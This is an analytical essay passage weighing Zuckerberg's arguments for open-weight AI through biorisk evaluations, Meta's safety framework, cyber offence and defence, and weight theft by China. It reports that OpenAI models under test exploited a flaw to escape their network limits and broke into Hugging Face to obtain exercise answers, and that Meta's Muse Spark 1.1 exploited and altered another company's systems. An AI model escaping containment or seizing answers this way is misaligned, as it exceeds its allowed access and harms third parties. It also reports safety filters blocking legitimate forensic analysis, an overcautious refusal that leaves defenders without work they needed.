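Meta also tested whether models could help with the specific obstacles that stop most would-be attackers. Its consultants wrote 44 tasks on chemical threats, biological threats and practical matters such as secrecy. Meta counted a task as at least "possibly enabling" if a model's answers earned half the available points. The version of Muse Spark it tested had not had the usual safety training. The strongest open model in the comparison, which Meta did not name, reached the threshold on 29 tasks, one fewer than Muse Spark. It did so on fewer chemical tasks (8 of 15, compared with 10), more biological tasks (9 of 16, compared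 with 8) and the same number of practical tasks (12 of 13).

In these tests, the unnamed open model also graded all the answers, including its own, and may have scored its own too high. Experts also disagreed about how to score some of the tasks. But Meta ran the models without internet access or other tools, so they could be more useful to an attacker than the results suggest.

Some open models also refuse few harmful requests. Meta tested several systems on BioTIER, a set of 501 requests about dangerous biology. Kimi K2.5 refused 21.2% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek-R1 13.3%, while Meta AI, the assistant built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0%. Not all closed models refuse reliably either. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 61.5%. The comparison favors Meta because it tested its own complete product against the bare paid interfaces of its rivals. Even so, someone seeking harmful help from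 Kimi K2.5 would usually not have been refused.

People who download a model can remove its safeguards and use it without the developer's oversight. For Muse Spark, Meta relies partly on monitoring users over long periods and deterring those who keep asking for dangerous help, but it can't do either when a model runs on someone else's computer. A developer that wants to release weights therefore has to find out how dangerous the model would be if someone tried to misuse it, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Two studies from August 2025 tried these approaches.

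### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* alongside gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in more than five years. Eric Wallace and colleagues assumed that a capable attacker would obtain the larger version, which has about 117 billion parameters, and train it further for harm, so they did this themselves first, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one copy to be as good as possible at biological tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking exercises. They then compared the results with o3 and the best open models of the time.

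Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It might have slightly raised the biological abilities available from open models. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the specially trained gpt-oss without such training. OpenAI cited these results when it decided to release the model.

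The comparison with o3 tests whether the model is dangerous in itself, so the result does not depend on which other open models exist. The comparison with open models applies the marginal-risk argument, and it becomes easier to pass each time a competitor releases a more capable one. In August 2025 gpt-oss passed both. A developer with a model as capable as Muse Spark could not count on passing the first, and would have to rely on the second or on better safeguards.

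OpenAI could not be certain that it had found the most damaging way to train the model, and attackers can return to the same weights years later with better methods. But Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker could do by training the model further after a release, whereas Meta's test of Llama 3.1 gave people the unmodified model.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, from the open research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tried to keep models from learning dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance* they trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered text. A keyword filter picked out documents containing suspicious terms, and a language model then judged which of those actually dealt with dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power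 needed for training.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Even after the researchers trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps, the models had not learned it well. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

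But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for instance through a search tool. This matters for the search-engine baseline because filtering removes a model's knowledge beyond what is on the web, but not its ability to read, combine and explain what is there. A weak model with a search tool may add little to a search engine, but a strong one could add a lot. The models in this study were also far smaller than Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over unchanged.

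Meta filtered the data for Muse Spark too, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The model still had plenty of general knowledge that could be used for harm. On multiple-choice questions about biology with harmful uses, Muse Spark scored 88.4% and the much smaller Muse Glimmer scored 86.5%.

### What Meta requires before a release

Meta wrote its first formal rules for dangerous abilities, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, six months after Llama 3.1. To be rated "critical", a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that it was the essential factor. To be rated "high", it had to give significant help towards a catastrophe without making it possible. Meta would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical one.

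The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, changed both the tests and the consequences. A model now counts as high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, meaning that it would be a material factor, and it can be critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so. For high-risk models, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", so Meta may release one once it has shown that safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". For critical models, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations".

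The process starts with tests on a version without safeguards, to find the upper limit of the danger. In biology and chemistry Meta looks for three outcomes:

- people with little or moderate skill getting known weapons of medium impact
- skilled groups getting high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones
- groups with extensive resources developing new biological weapons

If a model could contribute substantially to dangerous misuse, Meta adds safeguards and tests them. For example, it might accept a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of requests on BioTIER, and at least 40% when someone uses typical tricks to get around the safeguards. It may demand more of a riskier model. The 40% threshold is low for a high-risk model, since up to 60% of requests using those tricks could succeed.

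Meta says the same standards cover open and closed releases, but open releases require extra tests. Meta will train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable others could make it, and will judge its safeguards against attackers who can retrain it. If Meta opens a previously closed model, it must update the published risk report. The framework gives no figure for how well safeguards must survive retraining, and the BioTIER example is about refusals, which matter least once people have the weights. Read strictly, the rule would keep a high-risk model closed unless it had lasting safeguards, such as a lack of dangerous knowledge. In practice, the rule's strictness depends on Meta's executives, who decide whether the evidence is good enough. In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the criteria and check each release against them.

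The framework also uses more than one baseline. To qualify as a catastrophe worth tracking, an outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This is close to the letter's rule, but when Meta measures how much a model helps people, it compares them with a group that has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Each strong model that anybody releases therefore raises the baseline for later models.

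### Meta's own releases under these rules

Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them in place. The second rating applied to a closed product. Because Meta assumed users would not have the weights, it did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model maliciously. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the updated model might also be high-risk in hacking without safeguards.

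Muse Glimmer is an example of this moving comparison. Meta did not count it as "Frontier AI" because it was generally weaker than Muse Spark, so the framework did not apply. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk moderate or lower, partly because Glimmer had "strictly lower capabilities than larger open-weight models", which made new threats unlikely. The capability claim is true of Kimi K3, which beat Glimmer on all six of the biology and chemistry tests in the model card. It is less true of Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, which has more than ten times as many parameters as Glimmer but scored 11 points lower on the virology test. Glimmer was a clear step up from what Meta had released a year earlier, but it added nothing beyond Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was the right comparison for this decision because it was already public. Meta also ran Glimmer through its tests of the obstacles attackers face,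 so the release did not rest on the comparison alone.

Muse Spark Open is harder to judge. It is an open-weight version of the model line that Meta had twice rated high-risk without safeguards. Meta said the model met the release thresholds in its framework, by then called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, but did not explain how it had accounted for people who might undo the model's extra safety training. Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing security and performance (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

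### Zuckerberg's later answer on biology

In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg no longer relied on a comparison with web searches. He accepted that the abilities scientists need to design drugs could also help people make harmful compounds, and asked for humility because there are few precedents for estimating the risk. He wrote that bad actors have been able to make such compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps partly because it is less profitable than cyberattacks.

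Biological attacks may also be rare because they are difficult. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with ample money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and failed. It turned to the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Better models change little if attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, but if the obstacle is skill, we can infer little from past attacks about a world in which anyone can download a model that gives expert advice.

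Zuckerberg proposed two remedies that do not restrict models. He wanted governments to control the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to speed up the testing and approval of new treatments. Both would help against an attacker who used a Chinese model or no AI. Controlling materials works best when they are scarce. Meta makes the same point about nuclear weapons in its framework, where it treats access to materials as a bigger obstacle than expertise. In biology, models may help attackers get around the controls. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. Meta tested whether a model could disguise a sequence from such screening, and Muse Spark without its safety training scored 54 out of 100.

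He also wrote that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". That adjustment would come too late for weights already released, and stopping an attack that used them would depend on the people who control the materials and develop the treatments.

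## Does wide access let defenders keep attackers in check?

An AI model that finds security flaws can help both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Computer security is therefore a good test of Zuckerberg's balance-of-power claim that wide access is safer because large, well-resourced actors can check small bad ones. In 2026, open models helped some defenders, but they also helped attackers. The time needed to repair systems held defenders back most, and extra computing power shortened it very little.

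### What the claim assumes

Zuckerberg assumed in his letter that everyone would have similar models, that defenders would have more computing power, and that computing power would decide the outcome. To keep attackers in check, defenders would also have to act before the damage is done, which the letter did not discuss.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg's argument relied less on everyone having similar models. In the essay he published through Meta, he wrote that defenders would have more computing power and that "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well". Defenders can have more advanced models only if someone withholds the best ones from the public, at least for a while.

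Governments and large companies have more computing power in total than criminals, but it protects a dental practice only if somebody uses it to check the practice's software. A gang can use all its resources to attack that one practice. Zuckerberg's example in the letter was Meta's own social networks, where the company can see every account and delete the malicious ones it catches, but nobody has that kind of control over the internet as a whole.

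Some attackers are large. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed 75% of cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure to hostile states. The letter dealt with hostile states separately, but a water company has to defend against them and smaller attackers at the same time. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, made a related objection in 2024. He told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that he expected authoritarian states to use models like Llama to hold on to power.

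There is a good reason to think that more computing power helps defenders. A model looks for flaws by reading code, guessing where it might break and testing the guess, so more computing power means more guesses. If both sides use the same model, the side that searches longer will probably find most of what the other side finds. The trouble is that an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's systems contain 100 flaws, that its defenders have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, and that attackers have a 20% chance of finding each one. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attackers find at least one flaw the defenders missed is

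1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the defenders improve to 99%, the attackers' chance of success is still about 18%. Real searches overlap, so the defenders' true odds are better than this, but the defenders still have to be very thorough to be safe.

Computing power helps even less against some harms, such as epidemics. It may help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but people still have to test and manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients while the disease spreads.

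### One hacker with superintelligence, or everybody

In a 2026 essay, Zuckerberg defended the claim with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superhuman ability to hack, that person could probably break into almost any system. If everybody had it, he argued, people would use it to strengthen and update all systems, making them more secure than they are today. He argued similarly that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win bad cases, but that the courts would be fairer if everyone had one.

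The comparison with lawyers is weaker than it looks. In court, both sides know about the dispute and get time to prepare, and a judge makes sure each is heard. A hacker chooses the target and the timing, and the target may not find out for weeks.

Zuckerberg could still be right about where things end up. He expected his view to be "definitively true" once AI makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. Verified code comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as its specification requires. An attacker with more computing power gains nothing by searching it for a kind of mistake that the proof rules out. (The proof wouldn't stop somebody from logging in with a stolen password.)

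But the thought experiment compares only two situations, and neither resembles a developer's choice between publishing a new model for everyone at once and giving it to a few hundred defenders first. Both routes may lead to the secure world that Zuckerberg described, but they differ in what happens before then, while most of the world's software is still full of flaws.

### Time to exploit and time to patch

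Suppose a new model can find a flaw in a program that thousands of organisations use. The numbers here are invented. The program's maker has plenty of computing power and finds the flaw within a day of getting the model, then needs 14 days to write and test a patch. A large company installs the patch 2 days after it comes out, while a dental practice takes 40 days. Attackers need 5 days with the model to find the same flaw and build a working attack.

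The table counts days from the moment the program's maker gets the model.

| | Everyone gets the model on day 0 | Attackers get the model 30 days after the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack ready | day 5 | day 35 |
| Patch available | day 15 | day 15 |
| Large company patched | day 17 | day 17 |
| Large company exposed for | 12 days | 0 days |
| Dental practice patched | day 55 | day 55 |
| Dental practice exposed for | 50 days | 20 days |

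The sum behind each period of exposure is

exposure = time to find, patch and install − time to build the attack − head start

and the exposure is zero if the result is negative.

With twice the computing power, the program's maker might find the flaw in half a day, which would shorten everyone's exposure by 12 hours. If the dental practice installed patches twice as fast, its exposure would shrink by up to 20 days. More computing power helps more than faster patching only if the search takes up most of the time, and here it takes one day out of 55.

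A head start also only partly solves the problem, because attackers can compare a patched program with the old version to see what changed. If that took them 10 days without the new model, their attack would be ready on day 25, and the dental practice would be exposed for 30 days instead of 50.

AI can also help defenders write and install patches faster, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't use it as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt has few consequences. Defenders often get no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off a company's staff or break something its business relies on. Chismon wrote that some board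 members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence. A person therefore has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it.

The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, so Chismon was not dismissing the idea. He advised organisations to start with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat intelligence, and thought that safe autonomous defence was an unsolved research problem.

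### The attack on Hugging Face

The best support for the claim comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole login credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack. The company detected it with its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate serious alerts from routine ones.

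Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their paid interfaces. The analysis required sending real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours when it would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in the log left the company.

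Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing them on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced to measure their full ability. OpenAI had limited their network access to a server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises and broke in to get them.

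The incident shows that a capable model on a defender's own computers can be worth having even if it is not the best one available. Hugging Face was investigating an attack by stronger models backed by the resources of one of the world's largest AI companies. This reversed the balance Zuckerberg had in mind, but the defenders still contained the attack, although for a while they lacked a model that would do the work.

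Zuckerberg cited the incident in his essay but overstated the open model's role. He wrote that companies like Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face described using GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, and gave no sign that the model had helped write the repairs. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised choosing and testing a model for such work before an emergency.

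OpenAI later added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved security teams. A closed developer can therefore solve the same problem by approving defenders in advance, which open weights don't require, but Hugging Face got this access only after the attack. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that by August, worry about such incidents was helping open-weight models gain ground with businesses.

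### Meta's own model breaks into a company

Five days before Zuckerberg's essay came out, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked another company. Irregular, which was testing the model for Meta, had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. Meta told Reuters that the model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta's statement did not name the model. The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and also reported that it had altered the other company's internal systems.

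Two days later, the American senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg, describing an "autonomous attack" and questioning whether Meta's containment and monitoring were adequate. Irregular played the incident down, telling Reuters that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", and that Anthropic had disclosed the same problem with its test environment a week earlier. The break-in is not in dispute, but Muse Spark 1.1 got its internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had hacked their way out.

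Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model, so the incident doesn't show what people do with open ones. It is still relevant to the claim because Zuckerberg expected large, well-resourced actors to keep attackers in check. By the end of the summer, models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps businesses manage software flaws, was surprised by how long the developers took to notice. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), she said the developers should have been watching their models in real time.

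Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI noticed the attack. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that this happened only after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Axios also cited a Bloomberg report that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. If a company with that much computing power can be slow to notice an attack by its own models, it seems optimistic to expect it to catch attacks by other people's models in time.

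### More attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers were using ready-made programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security teams originally built such programs to test their own defences. The agency said the attacks cost little because the programs were widely available and attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

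Artex was the program getting the most attention. Attackers had reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. These systems search faster and more thoroughly than people working without such tools, learn from their failures immediately, and cost little to run at scale.

This counts against the claim that larger actors would hold small attackers in check, since open models were helping those attackers. An earlier NCSC assessment had expected capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. But the agency did not give separate figures for open models and resold access. The resellers' customers were using models through other people's accounts or interfaces, so keeping the weights private had not kept those models away from criminals, though a closed developer can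 at least cut off an account that it catches.

The agency also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI now takes minutes to find weaknesses such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

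This supports Zuckerberg's case in one way, because organisations could have protected themselves without using a frontier model or outspending anyone on computing power. But they had known about these practices for years, and many had not adopted them. Free access to a better model does not make organisations take basic steps such as deleting old access keys. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, made a similar point in an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing. It saw a growing divide between organisations that can use AI for defence and those that cannot, and noted that many utilities run industrial equipment whose designers never planned for such attacks.

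Meanwhile, large software makers were fixing their products at a record rate. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" when he launched the agency's annual review on 3 November. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. That fits with the agency's warning three weeks later, which described attackers using old weaknesses. So wide access may be making new versions of major programs safer while doing much less for organisations that run old versions or set them up badly.

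Those organisations are under growing pressure to patch faster. The dental practice in the example above took 40 days. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations on 1 December to install patches within hours and to expose less of their systems to the internet, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

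### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic had tried the opposite policy in April. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave it to selected defenders instead. They included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

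Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for a long time. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The head start worked as intended in both cases, because the developers fixed the flaws before Anthropic described them.

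In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, Anthropic announced that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 90.6% were real.

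Repairs did not keep up with the reports. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open source projects, who had patched 75 by its count. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, because they were short-staffed and already had a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Anthropic thought it had missed some patches and expected more within the usual 90-day period, but acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system.

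In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had patches, that Anthropic was withholding the details, and that the public had to take its word for the results. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic said it withheld the details because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. That is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the results. With an open-weight model, they could at least have run their own search.

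One figure in Anthropic's report supports wide access. In three weeks, customers of its new security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these companies were repairing their own code, whereas open source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The figure covers flaws of any severity, so it is not directly comparable with the 75. Still, it shows that ordinary organisations with a good model and control over their own software can fix many flaws. Opus 4.7 is a closed model, so wide access does not always require public weights.

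Restricting a model's release does the most harm to defenders who are not invited to use it. In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, the programme was reaching well under 1% of them. Organisations outside the programme benefit when the makers of their software fix their products, but they can't use the model to check programs they wrote themselves.

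Restriction also lets a company decide whose safety comes first. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that defenders would come to need access to such tools and asked how Britain could avoid depending on the firms that supply them. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said shared access to open models was important for protecting voting and benefits systems, though he didn't want everyone to depend on Meta's models either (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Zuckerberg went further in his essay and considered it most dangerous for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because nobody else could then check them.

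Anthropic did widen access over time. In October it opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions. Zuckerberg also moved towards giving defenders a head start. He planned to give the government early copies of new models, along with technical staff, so that it could secure critical systems before the public got the finished model. He thought this need not delay a release. But an unfinished copy may miss flaws that the finished model will find, and the head start is useful only if software makers and their customers install the repairs before the release. His proposal fits the example of the dental practice better than it fits the letter's picture of everyone having similar models at once.

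The American government did not plan to require any of this for open models. In early August officials told developers that its voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models, according to Reuters. Foreign developers do not have to wait either. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported a similar warning about open models from the UK's AI Security Institute. If somebody published an equally capable model on day 10 of the 30-day head start in the example, the large company would be exposed for 2 days and the dental practice for 40.

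## Would closing American models have kept them from China?

In June 2024, the month before Zuckerberg's letter, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for locking down American AI. In the *Lock down the labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leading companies treated security "as an afterthought" and were "handing the key secrets for AGI to the CCP on a silver platter". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) He wanted to protect both the weights and the "algorithmic secrets", the methods that let a company train a better model with the same computing power.

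Aschenbrenner and Zuckerberg agreed on most of the facts. Aschenbrenner described a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". He cited a security expert who thought that China could probably steal the most valuable weights if it made this its top priority, even if the companies did all they could to protect them. Zuckerberg concluded that closing models was futile, while Aschenbrenner wanted the government to help secure them, with data centres cut off from outside networks, vetted staff and constant security testing. He argued that even if these measures slowed research by 10%, the country would be better off keeping 90% of the progress to itself than letting rivals steal everything immediately.

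He was less worried about the models available then. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not help China much. By that reasoning, Meta gave away little of strategic value when it released Llama 3.1, but releasing much stronger models later would be dangerous.

Two days after Zuckerberg's letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a similar position in the Washington Post. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) reports that he wanted an American-led coalition to keep its lead over authoritarian governments. He put "robust security measures" first among the steps it should take, and also wanted clear rules on AI exports. Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google Cloud, compared the two texts and found that Altman thought the United States and its allies could keep Chinese spies out, while Zuckerberg assumed the spies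 were already in and that the best response was to move faster. Chavez also noted that each view suited its author's business.

### What closing the weights can achieve

Theft is feasible. Someone with access to the largest Llama 3.1 model could copy all 810 gigabytes in under two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have. But a Chinese lab can also benefit from American work without stealing a model, and closing the weights affects each of its options differently.

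| Route | What the laboratory gets | What stands in its way if the weights are closed |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the weights | the whole model | closing ends this route |
| Stealing the weights | the whole model | the developer's security |
| Distilling from the model's outputs | some of its abilities, in a model of the laboratory's own | account checks, usage limits and detection |
| Building independently | a model of its own | shortages of chips, money and expertise |

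The laboratory will catch up by whichever remaining route is fastest, so

delay from closing = the shortest of (time to steal, time to distil, time to build)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese laboratory would need 2 months to steal a new American model, 5 months to match it with the help of distillation and 12 months to match it alone. Closing the weights would then delay the laboratory by 2 months. Perfect security would extend the delay to at most 5 months, because the laboratory could still use distillation. To gain the full 12 months, the developer would have to prevent distillation as well. Preventing distillation but not theft would leave the delay at 2 months, because the laboratory could still steal the model.

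The best American models have been closed, so their lead over the best Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long closing a model delays China. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 had cut this lead from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five. Unless Chinese developers had been working from stolen weights, even perfect secrecy could not have delayed them much longer than that at the time. Such estimates date quickly. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out, though not all of those benchmarks tested hacking.

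A delay of a few months can still be useful. In the patching example above, even the dental practice was safe after 55 days, so a four-month delay before attackers got a comparable model would have been long enough. The letter's claim that closing models "will not work" is therefore too strong if the aim is to gain time, though it is about right for keeping an ability from China permanently.

### Llama in Chinese military research

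Closing a model's weights completely blocks only one route to it, downloading, and researchers linked to the Chinese military have used that route. On 1 November 2024, a Reuters story, carried by Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), described a paper that six Chinese researchers from three institutions had published that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. The researchers had adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for answering questions on military subjects. According to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, they hoped to use it for intelligence analysis, strategic planning, training and command decisions.

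Meta's licence terms banned military use and espionage. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but Daily Maverick (2024) reported that the company had few ways to enforce its terms once the weights were public.

The researchers may not have gained much from Llama. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was about a year old, and trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* reported that some experts questioned how useful the tool could be with so little data. In the researchers' own tests, ChatBIT reached about 90% of GPT-4's ability, according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes*, but those tests covered a narrow set of military questions and don't show that a small model was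 nearly as good as GPT-4 in general. Alibaba had also published open-weight models of a similar size by then, so the researchers could have started from one of those if Meta had kept Llama 2 closed.

Meta made much the same point, though more dismissively. A spokesperson called the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. A few days later, Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, argued that a worldwide open source standard for AI would emerge and that it should be American. Fortune (2024) noted the awkward timing, since Meta was now inviting American contractors to do roughly what the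 Chinese researchers had done without permission.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if Llama was good enough to strengthen American defence, a current version was probably of some use to the Chinese military too. The more defensible position is that Llama was useful to both militaries without being essential to either. ChatBIT therefore shows that a licence cannot keep a downloaded model away from a foreign army, but gives little reason to think that closing Llama would have held that army back. Releasing an open American model well ahead of anything China had would do more harm, and Meta has not released such a model since.

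### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

Zuckerberg argued against closing models mainly on the grounds that they could be stolen anyway. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published a study on protecting model weights, which Aschenbrenner called the best public resource on the subject. It describes five levels of security, from Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states when stealing a particular model is their top priority. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most AI companies at Level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching Level 5 could take five years of research and development. Companies also have too little incentive to pay for it, because much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole.

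In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. It also judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important American secrets, including model weights, according to War on the Rocks. Meta had also tried restricting a model, giving the first Llama only to approved researchers in early 2023, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week.

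This evidence supports Zuckerberg's premise that theft was possible, but China is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. A spy agency would not announce such a theft, and the victim might not know about it. The closest confirmed cases involve other secrets. In March 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged a Chinese engineer at Google with stealing confidential information about its AI technology. The Gladstone judgement concerns what China's spies could probably reach, and the public cannot check it.

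Several Chinese companies apparently used thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from Claude, as described below. If they had had Claude's weights, they could have generated as many answers as they liked on their own machines without anybody in America noticing, so they probably did not have them, at least not for the models they were querying. An intelligence agency could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself.

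If there was no such theft, Zuckerberg was wrong about why closing the models would fail. He warned about people copying the model files, while Chinese developers were getting much of the benefit by asking the models questions. Aschenbrenner missed this too, listing weights and algorithmic secrets as things to protect but not the answers that AI companies sell to their customers.

### The dispute over distillation

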